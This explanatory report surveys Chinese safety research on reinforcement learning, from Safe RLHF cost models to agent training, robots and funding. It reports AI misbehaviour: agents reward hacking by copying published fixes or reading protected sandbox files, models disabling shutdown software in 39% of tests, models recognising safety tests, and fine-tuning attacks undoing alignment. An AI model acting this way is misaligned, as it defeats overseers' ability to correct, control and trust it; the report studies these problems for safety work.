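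Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem to the rankings. When two answers are both safe, the cost model must still give one a higher cost, which may push that cost above zero. They argue that the problem grows with the data, because five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. This part of the argument is weaker than their examples, because Dai and colleagues' formula includes the safety labels of both answers in each comparison. Ten comparisons therefore have twenty label terms, and the ratio of comparisons to label terms stays the same as the data grow.

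One approach replaces rankings with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. In the BeaverTails experiments, however, a ranking-based cost model did better than classifiers. It beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in 83% of comparisons, while the better of two versions with 14 classifiers did so in 65%. The classifiers differed in design and training, so the two results do not show which approach is better.

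Pandit and colleagues also count any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. The nurse who asks about the fatal dose of a painkiller would get no answer. Although their title refers to certification, their guarantee again concerns the average cost. The guarantee requires a penalty weight of at least the highest possible reward divided by the permitted excess, or 100 for a top reward of 10 and an excess of 0.1. In practice they used a moderate weight and did not calculate the highest reward.

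### Who decides what counts as harm

Even an accurate cost model would only reproduce its annotators' judgements. A local data company recruited the annotators for Safe RLHF and kept 70 of about 200 candidates. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and the researchers later rejected batches of work that fell below the same level. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes "harm" in Safe RLHF largely what a few people at one university took it to be. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that the 14 categories may miss some harms.

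Whether an answer on a political topic counts as harmful depends heavily on the instructions given to annotators. BeaverTails lists discussion of divisive topics and political ideologies as a potential harm, but an annotator in another country might consider a frank answer about a government's record helpful. A draft Chinese standard from October 2023 has its own list of harms, including content that violates "socialist core values", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

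### What is still in use

By 2026 few people had a reason to use Beaver-v3 itself, but its data and formula were still in use. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) was an early paper that used both the BeaverTails data and the published reward and cost models. Models trained on *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the Peking University group's successor data set, were more helpful and less harmful than those trained on BeaverTails, but Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues still used BeaverTails as their main test in March 2026.

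Theorists have also begun to provide proofs to supplement the experiments. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers had only tested earlier versions empirically. It offers two algorithms that provably approach the best policy within the limit and allow for conversations of indefinite length. Such algorithms learn by testing slightly altered versions of the model on people, and some of these versions may exceed the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), from November, addresses this with a method for staying within several limits at once during training.

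*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. A developer could change the cost limit without retraining the model.

### How deep the training goes

After training lowers the cost, a little more training may raise it again. Jiaming Ji and other members of the Peking University group examined this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their explanation is statistical and does not attribute intention to the model, despite the title.

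The argument starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also compress it. A word that the model expected with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model therefore amounts to finding a short code for its training data. A model of limited size cannot fit everything perfectly, so it saves the most space by fitting the largest body of data well. For a language model, this is its pretraining text, which is far larger than any set of safety examples.

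Ji and colleagues derive that further training on a small amount of new material worsens the model's fit to each older data set at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. If the original text is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare the two data sets to springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches much further when pulled. The derivation treats a model as a simplified compression program and assumes a particular statistical distribution of text, which they name as the main theoretical weakness.

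Their first experiment tested whether undoing training is easier than doing it. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. With three base models and three data sets, this gave 27 comparisons. Training later versions on earlier answers produced the lower training error in all of them, though the gap was sometimes tiny. The smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The earlier models' answers may have been easier to predict, which would explain part of the difference.

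The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training began with better scores but lost them faster, after a small number of unsafe examples. The decline then levelled off as the models approached their original behaviour. This rebound was stronger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with half a billion, and it grew with the amount of original training text. The group scored the answers with the Safe RLHF cost model, so that model's errors affect the results. None of the models tested had been trained under a cost limit.

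According to Concordia AI, a separate team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara had already found that 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor were enough for such an attack. Several published Chinese and American models then produced harmful content while remaining useful for other tasks.

This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Users of a closed service can try to trick the model, but they cannot retrain it unless the company lets them. Once the weights are public, even a developer who has met a cost limit exactly cannot make anyone who downloads the model keep to it. Ji and colleagues say one remedy is to remove harmful material from the original training text, so that the model has less to return to, but they warn that this is expensive.

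## Reasoning models, agents and robots, 2025–2026

Safe RLHF scores a chatbot's answers with learned models of human judgement. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need these models, because an ordinary program can compare an answer with the correct one or run tests on code. The reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. By 2025 they were using it to train *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and *agents*, which carry out tasks on a computer.

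Models improve quickly when automatic checks score their work, because they can practise on one task after another without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows programming performance rising with the number of training steps. But a check only approximates what the developer wants, and training reinforces any behaviour that passes it, including behaviour the developer does not want.

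### How an agent learns to copy the answer

In a typical programming task, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project from before anyone fixed the bug. The agent changes the code, and tests check whether the repair works. Many of these projects are public, so the correct repair is already online.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the phone maker Xiaomi on its language model, uses the term "solution leakage" for cases where agents find the published repair outside the material they were meant to use and build their own repair from it. The report documents cases from five software projects. The tests pass, but the agent has not shown that it can work out a repair from the bug report, as it would need to do for a customer's new bug with no published repair.

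Training makes this more common, as a small example shows. Many algorithms let the agent try the same task several times and compare each reward with the average. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eight attempts start from the bug report, and three of those succeed. The other two copy the published repair, and both succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The attempts that start from the bug report average −0.125, while the copied ones average +0.5. The algorithm therefore shifts the agent towards copying, even though starting from the bug report sometimes succeeds.

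This is reward hacking, and it has many other forms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists agents that write the expected outputs into their code, and agents that call a required search tool but then guess the answer. It attributes this behavior to rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task and to checks that are easy to fool.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share a basic design and original training text. DeepSeek-V3 learned its final behaviour mainly by imitating good examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned it by reinforcement alone. On identical tasks, V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The two models differ in their whole final training, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement as the cause. But the same pattern appeared at other companies,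 with the rate rising from 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 6.8% for its reasoning model o1, and from 0.8% to 4.6% between two Google models.

These models are older, and developers have since learned to reduce the problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

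### Repairing the training environment

Xiaomi noticed reward hacking in early experiments and used the cases as training material. For each case, its model had to reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrite the step and continue with actions the task allowed. Xiaomi added these examples to an earlier stage of training and found that they improved the model's alignment. It also removes leaks from its training environments, attacks the environments to find any leaks that remain, and audits the agents' behaviour throughout training.

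DeepSeek concentrates on the *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer that an agent works in and the company then discards. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produces these sandboxes. Huang works at both DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. DSec can create three million sandboxes a day and run 380,000 at once, according to *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名* (克雷西, 2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

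At that scale, DeepSeek's agents found many shortcuts. Some tried to read answers from protected parts of the sandbox, and others looked for finished solutions on the network. Checking the final output could not expose these shortcuts, because the output was correct. Some agents also did damage without any apparent gain. One ran an overly broad file search that crashed the host machine it shared with other sandboxes.

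DeepSeek responded with two layers of control. One restricts which files and internal channels an agent can use, even if the agent has administrator rights in its sandbox. The other restricts network access to a list of addresses for each task. This list can change during a task, so an agent can download tools while setting up its workspace, then lose that access when the work begins.

DeepSeek also treats a crash as a failed run and reports it to the training program. This alone would not be enough to discourage risky shortcuts. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time, while a shortcut succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise crashes the sandbox. If a crash counts as an ordinary failure, the shortcut still gets twice the reward on average. The restrictions on files and networks matter more because they block the shortcut.

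Like the safety filter on a delivery robot, the controls work only against dangerous actions that somebody has anticipated. According to 克雷西, the DSec paper states that they cannot stop attacks on unknown flaws in the operating system, and that stronger models will find more ways round them.

Chinese developers also buy training environments from outside vendors. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026), who run an AI safety community in China, propose placing a team of auditors inside the companies to find and fix faulty environments. The auditors would regularly publish reports on the failures they see so that vendors and other testers could learn from them. CMLKevin and Sun say that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6 had leaks in the projects' version histories. The released copies may differ from those Xiaomi used in training,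 but the count suggests that preparing environments is harder than it seems.

The proposal is sensible because one repaired environment could help every company that buys it. It is at an early stage, and its sponsors are looking for money and partners. Access may also be difficult, since vendors have little reason to welcome reports of faults in their products.

### SafeWork-R1

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without really doing its task. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, used similar training to address harmful answers as well. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how the laboratory further trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that accepts text and images, in four stages.

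No simple program can check whether an answer is harmful, so the laboratory first built three *verifiers*, neural networks that score answers:

- The *safety verifier* learned from 45,000 examples with images, along with other data. Annotators sorted answers into six classes, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal", so that needless caution would also lose points.
- The *value verifier* judges whether an answer is good or bad in more than 70 kinds of ethically difficult situation. It learned from about 80,000 examples.
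- The *knowledge verifier* prefers correct answers that a model gives with confidence. It marks down lucky guesses, which a check of the final answer alone would reward.

In the first stage of training, the model imitated long worked solutions, many of them from stronger models. Reinforcement learning began in the second stage, first on general skills, then on safety, values and general skills together. The laboratory chose this order because models tended to lose their safety training when they went on to harder tasks. The Peking University group had found something similar when it trained safe models on new material.

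The third stage favours shorter reasoning. The laboratory had noticed that reasoning models often write unsafe material in their intermediate steps before giving a safe final answer. For general questions, the training program sorts the attempts by length and gives the shorter half a small bonus. If all the longer attempts are correct, each shorter one gains 0.025 and each longer one loses 0.025. In the laboratory's tests, a model trained this way also did better on safety and values.

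In the fourth stage, the model learns to search the web and to state how confident it is. Here the laboratory uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise accuracy while requiring the model's confidence to match its correctness, with a floor of 0.9. On four sets of test questions, the share of answers that were wrong but confident fell from 43% to 8%. Reliability rose from 0.56 to 0.75, still below 0.9, but a limit that a model meets in training may not hold on new questions.

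In the second stage, the laboratory's reward is a fixed weighted sum of four scores, for attention to the image, helpfulness, format, and the task, with safety included in the task score. With equal weights, an unsafe answer with full marks on the first three and none on the fourth would get 3 points, while a safe answer with half marks on the first three and full marks on the fourth would get 2.5. The helpfulness score is supposed to favour caution when a question is risky, which makes this outcome less likely, but the engineers still had to guess the weights. Safe RLHF used a multiplier for harm to avoid such guessing, but the laboratory did not.

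The scores improved on most tests.

| Test | What it measures | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Safe answers to harmful requests with images | 70.4% | 92.0% |
| MSSBench | Judging mixed safe and unsafe situations | 53.8% | 74.8% |
| SIUO | Text and image that are harmless alone but dangerous together | 38.2% | 90.5% |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions without refusing | 91.2% | 99.2% |
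| FLAMES | Harmless answers to hostile questions in Chinese | 39.1% | 65.3% |
| Five knowledge and reasoning tests | Average score | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 86.3% | 74.9% |

The average on the first four tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, so the laboratory's headline figure, a 46.54% improvement in safety, is not a gain in percentage points. The XSTest result is reassuring because a model that refused everything would score zero on it. The largest gain in general ability was on olympiad problems, where the score rose from 40.4% to 59.9%.

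The paper describes a fall of 11.4 points on IF-Eval as "no significant drop", although it is larger than the average gain of 7.7 points in knowledge and reasoning. The fall deserved more attention, because a model that follows precise instructions less reliably is also harder to control, which is a safety problem.

The laboratory also tried to provoke harmful answers in multi-turn conversations. The share of harmless responses rose from 60.6% to 90.2%, but the responses were judged by the same safety verifier that had supplied the training rewards, so the model may have learned to avoid only the harm that the verifier recognises. Laboratory staff read some of the conversations and found harmful content that the verifier had not flagged. The model also improved on public tests, so much of the gain is probably real, but 90.2% is likely too high.

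### The AI-45° law

SafeWork-R1 is meant to illustrate the *AI-45° law*, a principle that the laboratory proposed in 2024. *R²AI* (2025) explains that capability and safety, plotted on the two axes of a graph, should grow together along the diagonal. A short dip below the line is tolerable, but staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe. Staying above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

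Despite its name, the law is a recommendation about how people should develop AI. The angle has no fixed meaning because capability and safety have no common unit. SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 points on four safety tests and 7.7 on five capability tests, which makes an angle of about 73°. Under a literal reading of the law, the laboratory would have made its model too safe. Different tests could have produced an angle of 45° or 20°.

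The principle is more useful as an argument against releasing a stronger model with the safety work done for its predecessor. It also implies that safety and capability need not compete, and SafeWork-R1 is some evidence for this, except in instruction-following.

*R²AI* goes further and says that safety "must not be treated as a constraint or one-time guarantee". It proposes safety as an ability that keeps adapting to new threats. This contradicts constrained Markov decision processes, which treat safety as a constraint. *R²AI* is right that a cost function written today will miss some future attacks. But a robot that must not hit people still needs a limit, whatever else it learns. An engineer can test whether a policy stays under that limit, whereas "adaptive" safety has no comparable criterion for failure.

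### SafeVLA and its successors

Robots have changed in the same way as chatbots. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the robot's movements. It can handle far more tasks than a conventional controller, but it has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and there are no equations that describe the kitchen. Proofs like those that East China Normal University developed for small controllers therefore cannot be produced for these models.

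SafeVLA, from Peking University, applies a cost limit instead. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai, who had worked on Safe RLHF, co-wrote it with others. *VLA-Stem* (2026), a later paper on robot safety, lists SafeVLA in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes its design as a constrained Markov decision process with several costs, the same kind of problem as the delivery robot's but with a much larger policy.

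The harder part is deciding which behaviours should carry a cost. SafeVLA does this in four steps. It first defines *safety predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about what the robot is doing, such as "the arm is touching something it was not asked to move". It then looks for situations that provoke such behaviour, because a robot cannot learn to avoid a fragile vase if it never encounters one in training. Finally, it turns violations into costs and tests the trained robot in several kinds of scenario.

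The cost limit still applies to an average, and later researchers have focused on this weakness. *ShieldVLA* (September 2026) argues that methods with a Lagrange multiplier often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It uses the reachability approach that Tsinghua researchers had applied to cars and drones. A network learns from camera images to estimate which situations are still safe. Training improves the robot's performance inside this feasible region and teaches it to recover near the edge. A second model that understands images and text grades how dangerous each scene looks, so nobody has to label every step by hand.

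In its designers' own tests, across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The improvement on both measures suggests that SafeVLA's violations were not a necessary trade-off for completing more tasks. Like the earlier reachability methods with neural networks, ShieldVLA does not guarantee safety.

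*SafeDojo* (June 2026) keeps the cost limit but predicts violations by generating a video of what would follow from an action and estimating its cost. *VLSA* (2025) argues against relying on training for safety, because the robot's behaviour then depends on a model that is only probably right. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a safety filter that enforces explicit limits while the robot moves. An engineer could use both methods, and a robot trained under a cost limit should need fewer corrections from the filter.

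Robot safety scores can also be misleading. *MANIGUARD*, an August 2026 benchmark for robots that handle objects, checks each run against requirements written in temporal logic. It tested several models without further training on its tasks. Between half and four fifths of each model's apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched the object it was supposed to handle.

If a robot is safe in 80 of 100 runs, it engaged with the task in only 16 to 40 of those 80. In the rest, it was safe without engaging with the task, like the railway gate that never opens. *MANIGUARD* therefore recommends measuring safety and task completion together. It also found that extra demonstrations affect the two differently, so a company cannot assume that showing a robot more examples of the task will make it safer.

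### Training in a copy of a real room

Researchers cannot let a robot break real objects thousands of times as it learns, and hand-built simulators contain only the rooms that somebody has designed. SafeVerse builds simulated scenes from ordinary videos of real homes, offices or factories. Wang (2026), in *AI Safety*, explains that it identifies the objects and their layout, then rebuilds the scene within minutes in a world based on the video game Minecraft, where doors open, lights switch on and furniture moves.

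The operator can then make the room more difficult by having SafeVerse lock a door, change an object's appearance so that the robot may misidentify it, or move furniture into the robot's path. When the robot fails, reinforcement learning continues in the altered room. In Wang's example, a chair blocks the way to the goal. The robot fails at first, but after further training it finds another route or moves the chair.

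For a cost-limited robot, such a system could supply the situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, which SafeVLA needs for training. However, Wang presents only demonstrations and does not compare robots trained in the copy with robots working in the original room. Minecraft's simple physics is better suited to modelling routes and doors than braking distances or grip strength. The chair example also concerns reaching a goal, not avoiding harm, since a robot that has learned to push chairs aside would still have to learn not to push an occupied one.

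### Independent tests of Chinese models

Language models, unlike robots in a test room, can sometimes recognise a test from its wording. Researchers call this problem *evaluation awareness*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on tests by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. The laboratory put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to a level close to that of American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

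*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognise when they are being tested. According to the headline, they also adjust their behaviour. That is a stronger claim, because a model may note that a scenario looks fictional and still act as it would have anyway. Neo's founder, Clement Neo, is more careful, saying that developers' tests might not reflect how a model behaves after release.

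If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, testing can greatly understate the danger. For example, a model that acts dangerously in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, would act dangerously in only 2% of all tests.

The most detailed results come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members are from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It could still exploit gaps in monitoring, and it sometimes followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. In one such task, it stopped another agent's program to free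 memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere.

When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, though even that rate would be too high for a power station. A company that uses the model can prevent most of these failures by adding this one-sentence instruction, but it has to know that the instruction is necessary.

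Fangcun's researchers suggest that the behaviour comes from the model's tendency to finish its task. That would be consistent with a reward based only on completed work, since an agent cannot complete its work once it is switched off. But tests from outside the company cannot show which part of the training caused the behaviour. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so both percentages may differ in ordinary use.

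In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The difference reported in May is plausible given how researchers had trained models until then. Safe RLHF and most of SafeWork-R1's safety data concern requests that a model should refuse, but a model that refuses every request for a weapon can still disable the software meant to stop it.

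### Did academic methods reach the leading models?

There is some evidence, though it is weak, that academic research on safe reinforcement learning influenced companies' models and agents. SafeWork-R1 shows that safety training of this kind works on large models, and the laboratory that developed it repeated the training on three others with between 7 billion and 78 billion parameters, one of them derived from DeepSeek's R1. But the laboratory modified published models itself, so its results do not show that Alibaba or DeepSeek used its methods. DeepSeek's restrictions on agents work on the same principle as a safety filter, and one of the people behind them is also at Tsinghua. However, computer engineers were restricting programs' access to files long before anyone wrote about safe reinforcement learning, so the restrictions may not have come from that research.

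Neither Xiaomi's nor DeepSeek's account of reward hacking describes a cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier, and there is a good technical reason for this. A program can penalize cheating only if it can detect it, and if it can, the developer may as well give the attempt a reward of zero. A multiplier is useful when some amount of a cost is acceptable, but developers don't want an agent to copy any of its answers. Cost limits may fit other parts of an agent's work better, such as how often it interrupts the user or how much money it spends.

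The strongest evidence against wide adoption is that leading Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

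The count covers only what companies publish, so they could have trained all 857 models with a cost limit, or tested them, without reporting it. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so many are probably minor versions that would not need a full report. But important models also lacked one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it, although the company presented it as close to the best American models.

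Staffing may explain part of this. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They also report, based on conversations with employees, that project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to capabilities work and consider delays too expensive. Their estimate is informal, and they have an interest in showing a shortage because their own team could help fill it.

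In October 2026 Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a department for alignment and preparedness. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls this a rare public commitment by a major Chinese developer. The state-backed newspaper The Paper described Seed as the first leading Chinese AI laboratory with a separate department of this kind. Seed is recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and California, and promises them computing capacity comparable to what its model-building teams have. It also plans to seek independent tests and to work with universities.

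TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin will lead the department, with staff from the existing Responsible AI team and some from the Chat team. The department will write specifications for how models should behave, train and test models against them, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also try to keep agents within the limits that people have authorised. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses that kind of problem, but it is unclear from the reported plans whether Seed will use it.

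## Research groups and their funding

Most of China's safety researchers work at universities, though ByteDance's new department is an exception. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published its latest survey of the field on 14 July 2026. The survey identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). *AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI staff member Ng, outlines the country's rules.

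AI research as a whole in mainland China is similarly built around universities and public institutes, according to an index of AI papers covered in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). A few leading companies and newer laboratories have concentrated influence, whereas company researchers in the United States take part in a wider range of work.

### The main groups

The table includes groups that work on controllers and robots and groups that work on language models. The last column names the public body behind each institution. That body usually covers basic costs such as buildings and salaries, while individual projects often depend on separate grants.

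| Institution | Leading figure | Speciality | Public body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University, Institute for AI | Yang Yaodong | Cost limits for robots and language models | Education ministry |
| Tsinghua University, School of Vehicle and Mobility | Li Shengbo | Feasible regions for cars and drones | Education ministry |
| Tsinghua University, Conversational AI group | Huang Minlie | Safety of language models | Education ministry |
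| East China Normal University | Zhang Min | Proofs for learned controllers | Education ministry |
| Institute of Software | Xue Bai | Checking barrier certificates | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | Training and testing large models | Shanghai city government |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi | Tests for severe risks | Beijing city government |
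| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Huang Tiejun | Model evaluation, international meetings | Science ministry, Beijing city government |
| CAICT | Wei Kai | Testing commercial models | Industry ministry |

Some of these people also help write the rules. Zhou Bowen chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March, and Wei Kai is one of its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

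Few institutions work mainly on safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs. Yet Concordia AI found the laboratory's name on about one in ten frontier safety papers. The laboratory's budget would therefore be a poor measure of Shanghai's safety spending, even if the city published it in full.

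China has no single safety institute with its own budget, as Britain does. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as the counterpart to Britain's institute. Its Chinese name, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and its members keep their own staff and funding.

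### How Concordia AI counts papers

Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up 58% from about 36 in June 2025, but this compares only two months. If papers appeared at random at a steady rate of 46 or 47 a month, the two counts would differ by 21 or more only about 3% of the time. Papers come in bursts around conference deadlines, though, so a gap this large could occur by chance more often than that.

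Older figures make long-term growth more certain. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of about 6 papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. If the rules for selecting papers stayed the same, output roughly quadrupled between spring 2024 and spring 2026.

According to the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers, including preprints, to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It kept only those about "frontier" models, meaning large general-purpose models and potentially dangerous models for scientific research, for instance in biology. It sorted them into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes misuse and the detection of fake images. It left out military AI and most of what English speakers call security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

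Concordia AI identified key groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers who guide a project usually appear. A group qualified if one person held one of those positions on at least three frontier safety papers in a year.

The number of groups depends heavily on this threshold. The count fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024 because Concordia AI had raised the threshold, even though the monthly number of papers had more than doubled. With a fixed threshold, the count can grow quickly without anyone new entering the field, for example if every professor who supervises two papers a year starts to supervise three. The increase from 11 groups in 2024 to 28 in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of growth than the number of papers.

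"Chinese" is also a loose category here. The 11 groups in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing-based laboratory of an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety researchers were in the United States.

### What the counts leave out

Under Concordia AI's 2024 rules, Safe RLHF counts because it trains a language model. Trainify, CUP and Feasible Policy Iteration do not, because they train controllers for simulated machines. East China Normal University could not become a key group by publishing papers of this second kind, however many it produced. Concordia AI acknowledges that its focus on large models excludes many papers relevant to safety, and says it chose this focus to get a clearly defined set.

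That choice is reasonable for a survey of risks from the most powerful models, but it makes the counts a poor guide to safe reinforcement learning, because much of the Chinese work on the subject is in verification and control engineering. Taken as the whole field, the 57 papers would wrongly suggest that Chinese safety research began with chatbots, when the NSFC had started funding trustworthy software about fifteen years earlier.

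The selection also affects how the count divides by subject. Alignment was the largest category in 2024, while there were few studies of how models work internally. Concordia AI attributes this scarcity partly to its rules, which exclude the smaller models that much of that research uses. The NSFC has a dedicated programme whose aims include explaining how models reach their results, so the best-known count omits some of the research that the state most explicitly supports.

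### State grants

The state's funding streams differ mainly in who chooses the research question. A question might be, for example, how a delivery robot can stay within its safety limits on ice.

For an NSFC general grant, the researcher proposes the question. Outside experts review the application, and a panel then compares it with others in the same discipline. The proposal must persuade specialists that the idea is new, but it need not mention a national priority. He Jifeng and colleagues complained about the novelty requirement in 2018. A better proof for a braking controller may look like a small step to a reviewer even if it is exactly what a manufacturer needs.

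An *NSFC major research plan* starts with a theme. The NSFC publishes a guide to the topics it wants, researchers apply with projects that fit, and larger grants go to selected topics or to teams that combine earlier results. The trustworthy-software plan of 2007 worked this way, and in 2021 the NSFC began another plan, on explainable and generalisable AI (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法). It targets deep learning's lack of robustness, hard-to-explain results and dependence on large amounts of data.

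The ice project would fit under robustness, since a controller trained on dry roads has to cope with conditions it has not met. But the plan does not amount to a programme for safe reinforcement learning. A robot could explain clearly why it turned left and still hit a pedestrian. Since the 2007 plan, the emphasis has moved from proving that a system meets its specification to understanding and improving systems that have no full specification.

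The science ministry gives researchers less freedom. Under its National Key R&D Programme and the "New Generation AI" project, which runs to 2030, official guides set out tasks and the results that teams must deliver. Universities, institutes and companies often apply together. A researcher with a particular question would have to find a task that suits it, perhaps in autonomous driving, and promise a working system as well as a theory. The project comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, which emphasises testing, so a proposal to build a test track for robots would match the plan's wording more easily than a proposal to prove a theorem.

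The Chinese Academy of Sciences employs researchers and funds their work. It supports its own institutes, including the Institute of Software, and runs research programmes that they lead. Their researchers can also apply for grants from the NSFC and the science ministry. Long-term institute funding suits verification research, because a three- or four-year grant may end before the research produces working results.

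It is hard to tell which of these streams pays for most of the work, because acknowledgements normally list grants but not how much of each went into the paper. Joint work makes this harder, since each institution may bring its own grants, and about 60% of AI papers involve more than one institution, according to the headline figure in Caixin. The NSFC did continue to fund verification after the trustworthy-software plan ended, as shown by its support for the 2020 barrier-certificate paper by Zhao, Zeng, Chen and colleagues.

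Searching grant titles for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) would not solve the problem either. *Anquan* is such a broad word that the total would include a good deal of work on censorship and network security. It would also leave out a project on feasible regions that had only "autonomous driving" in its title.

### City laboratories

City governments can set up institutions instead of funding individual projects. Shanghai founded a laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024, and Beijing founded one that September. In its review of that year, Concordia AI reported no further news of the Shanghai laboratory, which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a body that has published a great deal.

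The Beijing institute has since produced *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for severe risks from advanced models. The last of the paper's 21 authors is Zeng Yi, who heads the institute and also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute therefore draws on an existing research group, and its output is not due solely to new money from the city.

City and national funding can overlap, as they do at the older Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in late 2018. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* names the science ministry as its backer, but the city government also supports it. The academy develops large models, runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval and has co-hosted meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discussed catastrophic risks. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, another state-backed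 institution, mainly provides computing power, and some of its researchers have worked on safety.

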